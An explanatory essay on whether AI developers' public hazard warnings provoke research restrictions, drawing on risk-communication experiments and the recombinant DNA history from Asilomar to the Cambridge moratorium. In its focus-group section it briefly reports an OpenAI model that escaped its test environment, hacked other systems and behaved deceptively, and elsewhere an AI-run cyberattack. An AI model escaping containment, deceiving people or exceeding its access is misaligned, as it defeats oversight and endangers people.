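# Does disclosing the hazards of frontier AI lead to restrictions on research?

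## The fear and the steps it assumes

A hazard disclosure is a public statement by a technology's developers that it could cause serious harm. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, have made many such statements, warning of cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that escape human control. People in the field disagree about whether this is wise. Some expect such warnings to frighten the public and lead to laws that stop useful research. Scientists working on recombinant DNA, genetically modified (GM) crops, nanotechnology, synthetic biology and gene editing had to decide earlier how much to say about the hazards of their work. Much of the evidence on whether disclosure leads to such laws comes from the histories of those fields.

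The choice of whether to disclose matters most before the harm has occurred and before outsiders have widely raised it. After that, developers who keep quiet are only declining to confirm a hazard that is already widely discussed.

### The case for keeping quiet

The argument for silence starts with the credibility of a developer's warning. Someone who warns about their own product seems to speak against their own interest, so newspapers and campaigners can quote the warning for years. Most readers cannot judge how likely the harm is and notice mainly how large it would be. Voters will blame politicians who do nothing if the harm occurs, but they are less likely to blame them for banning something harmless, because the people who would have benefited never learn what they lost. Politicians therefore restrict more than the hazard warrants, and the rule remains after the alarm has passed. The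 developer who spoke up bears only part of the burden, because the rule binds the whole field, including colleagues who thought the hazard small.

*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2026), comes close to this. It argues that one-sided alarm "easily leads to regulations that create worse outcomes for everyone", and that one bad state law could stifle AI development across the United States. Ng's precedent is nuclear power. Ng says it declined because of exaggerated fears that oil companies had promoted, and that millions of people died early from air pollution as a result. Ng's complaint extends well beyond candid developers to lobbyists, politicians and AI companies that play up danger to block free competitors. Ng also reports a finding that does not fit this fear well. A British group tested messages meant to raise alarm about AI, and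 the claim that AI will cause human extinction largely failed, while messages about warfare, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children worked better. If that is right, the developers' gravest warning is also one of the least likely to frighten people.

The worry is older than today's models and not limited to AI. The Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI* summarises an early review of researchers' opinions by the blogger Scott Alexander. He found sceptics repeating that anyone who demanded bans on AI research was an idiot. Alexander, who took the risk seriously, agreed. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reports that in 2006 the science fiction author David Brin wanted a debate about the danger of sending radio messages to possible extraterrestrials. He considered going to journalists but preferred to settle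 the matter among colleagues, because publicity could damage the reputation of the whole search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

It is uncertain how many AI researchers share the fear. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people who had published AI papers and were asked in the summer of 2024 what one thing about AI worried them most. Regulation came up in 4.0% of the answers, a figure that combines people who wanted more of it with people who wanted less. Public misunderstanding of AI came up in 5.4% and hype in 5.1%. One respondent's answer, "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions", covers nearly the whole fear. These shares are small, but the question missed anyone who ranked this worry second. Also, 77% of the sample worked in universities or research organisations, so the result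 is weak evidence about the companies that build frontier models.

Some people want the outcome that Ng fears. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than harsh regulation or a formal moratorium, meaning a temporary halt to a defined kind of research or approval. In his account, people see harmful things as evil and extend that judgment to anyone involved with them. Talented researchers would leave for work that did not shame their families. Investors would drop AI from their funds, and suppliers of chips, computing and legal services would refuse to work with AI companies. Laws would then pass easily, as bans on chemical weapons did after the First World War made gas abhorrent. Miller has said that the right amount of stigma would pause AI for a few decades without provoking violence.

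Stigma may not attach to a technology as broad as AI, since people who loathe autonomous weapons can still like translation tools. AI researchers can also work in private more easily than virologists, who need secure laboratories. A stronger argument for disclosure is that Miller expects the stigma to be triggered by mass unemployment, sexual uses of AI, and killing with AI, which people would see for themselves. If Miller is right, developers who stay silent about hazards gain little protection from stigma.

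An opposing theory holds that candour protects a field, because warnings help to prevent the accidents that bring heavy restrictions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long objected to colleagues who treat any mention of risk as an attack on AI. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he replied that there would be no benefits if the risks were not mitigated, and argued that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima curtailed nuclear power. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, gives a corporate version of the theory in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Part of Anthropic's founding rationale was that publishing detailed risk analyses would improve public oversight.

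### Four steps from warning to restriction

The fear is a claim about a sequence, and each part of the sequence leaves its own kind of evidence.

1. Disclosure. The evidence is a dated public statement in which developers name a harm. A private memo does not count, nor does a warning that came only from journalists or campaigners.
2. Public alarm. The best evidence is a series of opinion surveys, some from before the disclosure, in which worry rises afterwards. Protests and letters to representatives help. Press coverage on its own shows only that editors were interested.
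3. Political or funder response. Hearings, bills, official statements and proposed changes to grant terms all qualify, provided they refer to the hazard that the developers disclosed.
4. Research restriction. This is a rule, funding condition or ban that stops or delays research. It has to be in force, and there should be projects that stopped or waited because of it.

The sequence can break at any step. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling from that year in which about 60% of respondents supported the pause and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. No general pause followed. Telling a pollster that you support a pause takes little effort, and a majority that supports one may still vote based on other issues.

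Disclosure can also lead to a political response without frightening voters first, because politicians can read the disclosure themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* recounts that the US senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. His call is a political response, but it doesn't restrict research unless it leads to a rule that delays research.

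### Backlash, requested limits and product rules

A restriction that follows a warning does not by itself confirm the fear, because it may be a requested limit, meaning one that developers themselves called for or adopted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked in September for slower AI development. By the end of November, the proposals included a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. If Congress enacted that pause, it would be restricting research as Anthropic had asked.

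Backlash is restriction or hostility that the developers did not ask for and that goes beyond the hazard they disclosed. A rule that fits the disclosed hazard is ordinary regulation, even if nobody in the field requested it. A single law can combine ordinary regulation and backlash, with a core that developers proposed and additions that they opposed. Hostility can also occur without any restriction. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reports that someone allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and that Altman answered that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

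In AI debates, "backlash" can also mean a reaction against the people who warn of AI's risks. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) blames sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 for such a backlash, after which policymakers focused on AI's opportunities and neglected its risks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* rejects that account as blaming the pessimists. If warnings did make politicians less willing to act, that would not support the fear that warnings lead to restrictions.

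Developers also have competing interests. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the US president, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Critics of this kind think the warnings are meant to bring about restrictions. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no company ties are just as concerned. That is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show whether a sincere company's proposals would burden its rivals more than itself, and one developer may request a limit that another developer experiences as backlash. A company's requests are at least easier to check than its motives. Amodei, for example, says he has "never advocated" a ban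 on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Such a ban would therefore not count as a limit Anthropic requested, even if lawmakers cited Anthropic's warnings when they passed it.

Rules on selling, labelling or reporting are different from restrictions on research. A law that makes supermarkets label GM food doesn't stop any experiments, and neither does a duty to report accidents. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and a critic of Anthropic's warnings, makes the same distinction. In remarks published by the CFA Institute (2026), he said "Do not regulate research and development" and argued that regulators should look at deployment. But a sales ban can shrink research by removing the reason to fund it. And AI companies learn a great deal by training and releasing the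 models they sell, so a rule about products can delay research too. Such rules count as restrictions on research if research actually stopped or slowed.

### The five earlier technologies

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. They cut out a stretch with enzymes, attach it to another piece and put the result into a living cell, often a bacterium, which copies it as it divides. The method dates from the early 1970s, and biologists met in 1975 at Asilomar in California to agree on safety conditions for it.

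GM crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered using laboratory methods of this kind, rather than by crossing plants and selecting among the offspring as traditional breeders do. Most GM crops grown today survive a particular weedkiller or produce a protein that kills insect pests. Farmers began planting them on a large scale in the mid-1990s.

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. At that size a familiar substance can become more reactive or change colour, which makes it useful but also makes its effects on the body harder to predict. The term also covers the more speculative idea of machines that would build things molecule by molecule.

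Synthetic biology applies engineering methods to living things. Researchers design a genetic sequence on a computer, have it made chemically, and put it into a cell to give the cell a new function, such as producing a drug. The same methods can produce a virus from its published sequence, so the field overlaps with research on dangerous pathogens.

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a cell's genome. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a short guide molecule to lead a cutting enzyme to the matching stretch of DNA. Researchers adapted it for gene editing in 2012. Edits to an embryo, egg or sperm cell can pass to later generations.

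Four of the five cases are related. GM crops, synthetic biology and gene editing all grew out of recombinant DNA, and the people who argued over the later techniques knew what had happened to the earlier ones. The four are therefore weaker evidence on whether disclosure leads to restrictions than four independent cases would be.

### Why causation is hard to establish

If developers disclose a hazard and a restriction follows, the hazard itself may have caused both. An accident or an alarming experiment can prompt scientists to speak and legislators to act, and the legislators might have acted even if the scientists had said nothing. Ng attributes the decline of nuclear power to manufactured fear, while Russell attributes it to accidents, noting that the industry's net additions per year from 1991 to 2010 were about a tenth of what they had been just before Chernobyl. In neither account did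 the decline begin with a warning from the reactors' developers, so this example, which people often cite in this debate, is poor evidence about disclosure.

Timing can rule out a disclosure as the cause of an earlier restriction, but it can't show that the disclosure caused a later one. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell noted that after the 2023 pause letter China announced rules that some people read as a ban on large language models, and added, "I don't know if there's a causal connection". Better evidence would be officials citing the disclosure as their reason, or a rule whose scope matches the disclosed hazard rather than some other grievance. Comparing countries also helps, because if the same warning reached several and only one restricted research, something besides the warning made the difference.

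A harder problem is that nobody sees what silence would have brought. People who voice the fear tend to compare disclosure with a world in which the hazard never comes to light. But silence can fail. Write q for the chance that the hazard comes out anyway, through an accident, a leak or an outside critic. Then:

chance of restriction after silence = q × (chance if it comes out) + (1 − q) × (chance if it stays hidden)

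In an invented example, the chance of restriction is 30% after an open disclosure, 5% if the hazard stays hidden, and 60% if it comes out after the developers kept quiet, because they then seem to have covered it up. If q, the chance that a hidden hazard comes out, is 20%, silence carries a 16% chance of restriction and is safer than disclosure. If q is 50%, silence carries a 32.5% chance and is slightly worse than disclosure. The two chances are equal when q is about 45%. So the fear depends on how long a hazard can stay hidden and how much more harshly the public and politicians treat developers who hid it, and its proponents seldom estimate either.

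The cases that people cite are also a skewed sample. AI Impacts looked for episodes in which scientists weighed whether their own research might be catastrophic, and found five. One concerned a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. In 1999, press reports that it might create black holes worried members of the public, and the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to assess the danger. The committee found disaster very unlikely, and the collider started up the following year. Because no ban followed, the episode makes a poor cautionary tale. A warning that nobody noticed can't serve as one either, and may leave no trace for historians to find. Recombinant DNA, GM crops and the other commonly cited cases are well known partly because people fought over them, so the proportion that ended in restriction probably overstates the risk that an ordinary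 warning will lead to one.

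## How people react when a developer admits a hazard

We can't observe what would have happened if developers had stayed silent, but experiments can approximate that comparison to test whether disclosure causes alarm. Researchers randomly choose who reads a warning, then compare those readers with people who did not read it. Few of these experiments involve a developer warning about its own technology. Most concern mobile-phone radiation, food or company scandals, so applying the results to AI developers takes some care.

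### How a warning could grow into alarm

In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a theory they called the social amplification of risk. Most people learn about a hazard second-hand, from journalists, campaigners, officials or friends, who each pass on only part of the information and add an interpretation. Concern tends to grow if coverage is heavy, experts quarrel in public or the story is dramatic. The reaction has effects of its own, such as lost sales or new regulation, which can spread to other companies and technologies.

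Developers who fear disclosure seem to have something like this in mind. But the theory also covers attenuation, in which the same people play down a hazard until hardly anyone worries about it. The theory explains how a mild disclosure could lead to harsh rules, but gives no estimate of how often that happens.

Work published in 1993 by the psychologist Paul Slovic gives a reason to expect the worse outcome. He asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news events at a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust more than good news raised it. Slovic thought this was partly because an accident is a definite event, while years of safe operation give people nothing in particular to notice. People who already distrust an organisation also tend to discount good news about it. One of the few events that raised trust strongly was the creation of a local board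 with legal power to shut the plant down.

Admitting a hazard and being caught hiding one are both bad news, so this asymmetry doesn't show which would lose a developer more trust.

### Telling people about precautions

The most direct experimental support for keeping quiet about hazards comes from research on mobile-phone radiation. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) gave short texts to 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck. Every text mentioned a debate about the risks and an international commission's view that existing exposure limits protected the public. Three of the four versions added a precaution: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or adopting Switzerland's limits, which were ten times stricter. People who read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who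 didn't, although the difference for keeping exposure as low as possible fell just short of statistical significance. The choice of text accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in how threatened people felt.

In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in deciding where masts should go. Feelings of threat did not rise significantly this time, but trust in public health protection fell. Wiedemann and Schütz concluded that people take a precaution as a sign that the danger may be real.

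The effect looks smaller in the research as a whole. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) combined the results on precautionary information about electromagnetic fields. This information raised perceived risk by 0.16 standard deviations for phones and 0.17 for masts. A randomly chosen person who had read about precautions would be more worried than one who had not about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the text had made no difference.

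Even that may be too high for the general public, because many of the early experiments used students. Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field*, tried to reproduce the effect with 1,717 Australians, using quotas for age, gender and region. People who read about precautions were not significantly more worried than people who read only that the limits were safe. The researchers also tested two ways to make the advice less alarming. Explaining why the authorities offered it made no measurable difference. Explaining how well the precautions worked backfired, because readers then rated phone calls without precautions as more dangerous, by a third of a standard deviation. A developer who describes an effective safeguard may likewise draw attention to what could happen without it.

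In the newest of these experiments, concern and trust moved in the same direction. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) tested advice about phones and 5G on 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece. German readers of the advice rated the danger of using a phone without precautions at 3.56 out of 7, compared with 3.21 for people who had read only the basic text. The rise in Greece was smaller and not quite significant. Trust in radiation authorities was slightly higher among readers of the advice, by 0.16 points in Germany and 0.19 in Greece, although the researchers had expected it to fall. Only the Greek difference in trust became significant, and only once the analysis accounted for how much people cared about the topic. Neither country showed a clear rise in both concern and trust, so the evidence is only suggestive,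 but it counts against the assumption that more worry must mean less trust.

Worried people who trust the developers may support whatever limits the developers ask for, while those who distrust them have a reason to want limits the developers would oppose. Backlash seems more likely to start with the second group.

### Confessing before someone else tells

People in the phone experiments who did not read about precautions had no chance to find out later that someone had kept quiet, which are the conditions most favourable to silence. Research on "stealing thunder" is relevant when silence fails. Claeys, Cauberghe and Leysen explain in *When to Say What During Crisis Situations* that the term means an organisation breaks the news of its own crisis before others discover it.

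In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2025) pooled six of their own experiments, with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. Participants read about a politician who had accepted money from a prohibited donor, or a doctor whose poor care had harmed a patient. Some learned of it from a third party and others from the man himself. Confessing made him seem more trustworthy, but the effect was modest, with a correlation of 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The effects on his credibility and apparent expertise were even smaller.

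In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students rated the politician's trustworthiness out of 9. He scored 3.8 when a committee exposed him, 4.8 when he confessed, and 5.6 when he also explained why he was confessing. Confessing without an explanation left him below the middle of the scale, and adding the explanation raised his score about as much as confessing had.

Results for companies are less consistent. In the three experiments in *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2014), self-disclosure helped companies that already had a poor reputation and made no difference to companies with a good one. *Should the shady steal thunder* (2018), an experiment with 273 Dutch participants, found that self-disclosure worked better than exposure by others when a product had caused harm. *An experimental study into the effects of self disclosure* found the opposite pattern, with no advantage for harmful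 products and a clear one for moral failings. A dangerous AI model would presumably count as a harmful product, so the last two studies conflict on the case that matters here.

Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016) found in *Is old news no news* that after an organisation had revealed its own crisis, participants paid less attention to later bad publicity, and what they did read damaged the organisation's reputation less. If journalists and campaigners react in the same way, early disclosure would make the later coverage that developers fear somewhat less damaging.

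Experiments on confessions can only partly show how people would react to warnings. The politician in the main experiment had already done something wrong and had returned the money. A developer who warns of a future catastrophe has usually harmed nobody yet, but is still building the technology. The public might naturally ask why, and these experiments did not test how people react to someone who warns of a danger while continuing to create it.

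### Uncertain facts and existing opinions

Developers who warn about the future usually have to admit that they don't know how likely the harm is. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They presented facts and figures on topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and most of that fall came when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

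Those were mostly ordinary statistics, and people may react differently to an uncertain danger. Wiedemann and Schütz added to some of their texts that scientists doubted whether existing protection was sufficient, and this changed neither fear nor trust. But Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft cite a 2012 experiment by Longman and colleagues in which uncertainty raised perceived risk and lowered credibility. There is little evidence that admitting uncertainty does severe damage, though a developer would still do better to give a range than to say vaguely that nobody knows.

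People's existing attitudes may matter more than the wording. In 2003 Joachim Scholderer and Lynn Frewer published an experiment comparing several ways of informing people about GM food, with more than 1,600 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain. None of them improved attitudes, and all of them made people less willing to choose GM products than people who had received no information. Scholderer and Frewer attributed this to the material reminding people of a dislike they already had. This is discouraging for a developer, because even messages that admitted no danger put people off.

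GM food was already controversial by then, but nanotechnology was unfamiliar to most Americans when Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues ran an experiment with about 1,800 of them, published in 2009. One group read nothing about nanotechnology, and the other read a short, balanced account of its possible risks and benefits. Josh quotes the physicist Richard Jones on the outcome in *NanoPhobia … Phobia*, a post for the Foresight Institute. Given the same facts, people who liked free markets and respected social elites approved of nanotechnology more as they learned about it, while people with egalitarian and communal values found more to worry about.

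A disclosure therefore affects different groups differently. An average effect close to zero could hide one group that became calmer and another that became alarmed, and the alarmed group might be the one that writes to its representatives. Developers can't prevent this by choosing neutral words, since Kahan's text was balanced. Having people with different outlooks deliver the same facts might work better, but the experiment did not test that.

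### Warnings about AI

In recent experiments, talk of AI catastrophe raised concern slightly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw either five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or no headlines. The headlines about the threat to humanity raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31 points, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

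Participants considered immediate harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs, more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw. Reading about catastrophe did not reliably reduce their worries about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for petitions and, in one experiment, for AI policies, but they do not report those results in the main text of their article. Their published estimates therefore cover alarm, but not whether it led anyone to want a restriction.

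Raising someone's estimate of a risk is different from getting them to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* relays a British result that agrees with this. The finding suggests that a developer's forecast of lost jobs may mobilise people more than a warning about extinction.

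Support for restrictions seems to depend partly on tone. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI catastrophe raised perceived risk the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Hopeful messages raised support for regulation more, apparently because they also persuaded people that regulation could work. If so, a developer who describes a danger and proposes a workable limit may build more support for that limit than for a halt.

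In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between regulatory proposals that varied in several ways, including whether they aimed at safety or innovation. Those who saw AI mainly as a risk preferred safety-oriented rules more strongly than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. The two groups differed less on other features, such as national or international control. But the researchers only measured how risky respondents thought AI was and didn't try to change their views, so the result can't show that making people more worried would change their choices.

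Focus groups provide the most relevant evidence on whether it matters that an AI company is doing the warning, though they are weaker evidence than randomised experiments. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on sessions in July and August 2026 in which Americans reacted to scripts arguing for AI safety rules. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

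The second script replaced the three executives with an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Participants who might earlier have dismissed the danger as fearmongering now found it plausible, and many were horrified. Engagious had changed other parts of the script too, so the incident may not fully explain the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that people are more alarmed by a description of something a developer's model has done than by the developer's opinion about the future. Publishing an incident report could therefore be riskier for a company than publishing such an opinion.

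Suspicion about motives may explain part of the difference. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Altman called Amodei's warnings "fear-based marketing". In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling describes such warnings as partly fundraising and partly ego, though others quoted there think they reflect real concern. The stealing-thunder research offers some support for this explanation. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that self-disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. AI executives can't count on audiences being unaware, because their rivals publicly call the warnings marketing. None of these AI studies gave people an identical warning and varied only whether a company, an academic or an official delivered it, so the effect of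 the speaker is still mostly guesswork.

### From survey answers to political action

Survey experiments exaggerate some effects of a warning. In the 5G experiment, participants had to stay on the page of text for at least 30 seconds, and the researchers excluded hundreds of people who failed attention checks. Readers of a company's risk report can skim it, and most of the public will never open it. Participants also usually answer within minutes, before they have heard a rebuttal or forgotten the message.

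In other ways such experiments could understate the danger to developers. Social amplification takes weeks of repetition, argument and imitation, and a single exposure to five headlines includes none of these. A quarter-point shift is good evidence that not every warning causes panic, but it can't rule out the rare warning that sets off a national campaign. Several AI company heads privately told Axios that they feared a campaign of this kind, a movement to "ban AI" before the 2028 US election.

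People who protest may be objecting to something other than the hazard a developer has admitted. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, but the protesters it describes are objecting to power and water bills, constant noise and spoiled landscapes. Such complaints could delay a building project even if no developer had given a warning.

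In the first round of focus groups, participants supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious recommends measures including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a shutdown switch and stronger export controls on chips. If people want such rules anyway, more alarm would add little support, and politicians who pass them may not have been responding to a warning. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Most of the recommended measures would let research continue, although compulsory testing could slow it if developers had to wait for the results.

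## Recombinant DNA, where scientists gave the first warning

The inventors of the recombinant DNA technique were the first to warn about its hazards, before it had harmed anyone and when few people outside molecular biology had heard of it. The reaction lasted from 1974 until about 1982, far longer than any survey experiment, and went through all four steps of the feared sequence: alarm, hearings, bills and limits on research. But scientists had asked for most of the limits themselves, and Congress passed none of the bills.

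### A cancelled experiment and two public letters

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals. His laboratory intended to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* afterwards, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Janet Mertz, one of Berg's students, described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to say he feared that escaped bacteria could carry cancer genes into people.

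*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) collects participants' recollections of what happened next. Berg was annoyed and argued back, but the colleagues he consulted mostly shared Pollack's worry. Berg thought the danger was small but couldn't show that it was zero, so in 1972 he joined the DNA in a test tube without putting it into bacteria.

The public heard nothing of this restraint among colleagues. A year later Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, made the technique much easier. They cut the DNA with a single enzyme and put the result into *E. coli*, the step Berg had avoided. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg as saying that their method "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

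Boyer described the work in June 1973 at a conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire. The next morning the scientists there voted overwhelmingly to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. They also voted, by a smaller majority, to publish the request, which suggests that some would rather have asked privately. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, signed the letter, and *Science* printed it in September.

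The Academy turned to Berg, who was already getting calls from scientists who wanted materials for alarming experiments and had not thought about the dangers. He formed a committee, and in July 1974 it published a second letter. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

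- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

The letter urged care with experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not call for a halt to them. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories acknowledged that they were making "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

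David Baltimore, one of the signatories, recalled that the committee focused on the two types of experiment whose dangers were easiest to see, because vaguer warnings would have met more resistance from colleagues. Every laboratory appears to have complied. This was a requested limit by the definitions used here, and it restricted the work of the people who asked for it, including Baltimore, who set aside his own studies of polio.

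Some scientists already feared the consequences of disclosure. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate could bring "harmful restrictions on all scientific research". Another scientist, Irving Crawford, called the letter and the planned meeting an open invitation to a growing bureaucracy.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar for four days in February 1975, along with a few lawyers and roughly 16 journalists. Berg later said the organisers invited the press so that the meeting would not look secretive. The reporters agreed to publish nothing until it ended.

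The scientists argued for three days. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to resume work with or without rules. Berg noticed that people readily saw risks in other people's experiments but seldom in their own. According to Time's *Doomsday*, lawyers explained on the last evening that an injured technician might sue the head of a laboratory, and that an escaped organism could lead to a legal disaster. Many attendees thought this session changed the outcome.

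Berg's committee wrote its recommendations overnight. Its members expected to lose a vote and had decided not to hold one, but a participant insisted. No more than five or six people opposed any part of the text. Cohen, who was one of them, thought others had been afraid to disagree, so the consensus may have been weaker than the show of hands suggested.

The recommendations ended the moratorium for most experiments, matched precautions to the estimated danger, and deferred a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any existing laboratory. They also called for weakened bacteria that could not live outside a laboratory, and for precautions in work that the 1974 letter had not restricted. The scientists had therefore asked for limits that were milder than the moratorium but applied to much more research.

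NIH took 16 months to turn this into detailed guidelines, under pressure from both sides. When one draft looked weaker than the Asilomar text, 48 biologists petitioned for stricter rules. The final version, issued on 23 June 1976, gave each kind of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes.

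| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard laboratory practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Negative air pressure, so that air flows into the laboratory and not out |
| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the deadliest known pathogens |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the gut |
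| EK2 | A weakened strain of which about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose safety researchers had checked by feeding it to animals |

The weakened strains were less safe than their designers believed. The Harvard geneticist George Church told Grace that his group later repeated some of the tests and found that the weakened bacteria could survive on nutrients from wild *E. coli* that had broken open.

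The guidelines were legally a condition of funding. Baltimore estimated that NIH then supplied more than 90% of the money for such research, and some private funders adopted the same terms. DeWitt Stetten, an NIH official, said in *Genetic Engineering*, a March 1977 episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that compliance was not really voluntary because "we have one very important sanction; namely, money". Companies without NIH grants could ignore the rules but followed them anyway. Berg thought they feared that their neighbours would picket them and shut them down.

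### The Cambridge moratorium

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on whether to let Harvard University do research under them. Harvard wanted to renovate a laboratory for work at a higher containment level. Some of its own biologists objected, and on 8 June the *Boston Phoenix* put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, called the hearing and warned of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein".

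The scientists' own precautions had helped cause this. Without containment levels, Harvard would not have needed to build a special laboratory, and the experiments might have gone ahead on an ordinary bench without anyone asking the city.

Residents picketed with signs demanding "No Recombination Without Representation". Councillors asked whether the risk was zero, and the scientists answered with probabilities, which were poorly received. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalled in Cambridge Day (2026) that people treated the scientists' willingness to pause as an admission of guilt. That is one man's memory after 50 years, but it matches Wiedemann and Schütz's finding that people take a precaution as a sign of danger.

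In July the council voted for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. Time describes it as an agreement by Harvard and MIT to stop P3 work, so less hazardous experiments could continue. The council also appointed a review board of residents with no experience in biological research, including a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours.

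The board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977 the council, including Vellucci, agreed unanimously. The new ordinance required safety training for laboratory workers and put technicians on the committees that oversaw experiments, according to a record at the National Library of Medicine.

The moratorium fits the definition of backlash. Harvard and MIT had not sought it, and it stopped work that NIH had just decided was safe enough to do. The ordinance is closer to ordinary regulation, because it addressed the hazard the scientists had disclosed and mostly copied their precautions. After months studying the evidence, residents reached nearly the same answer as the experts.

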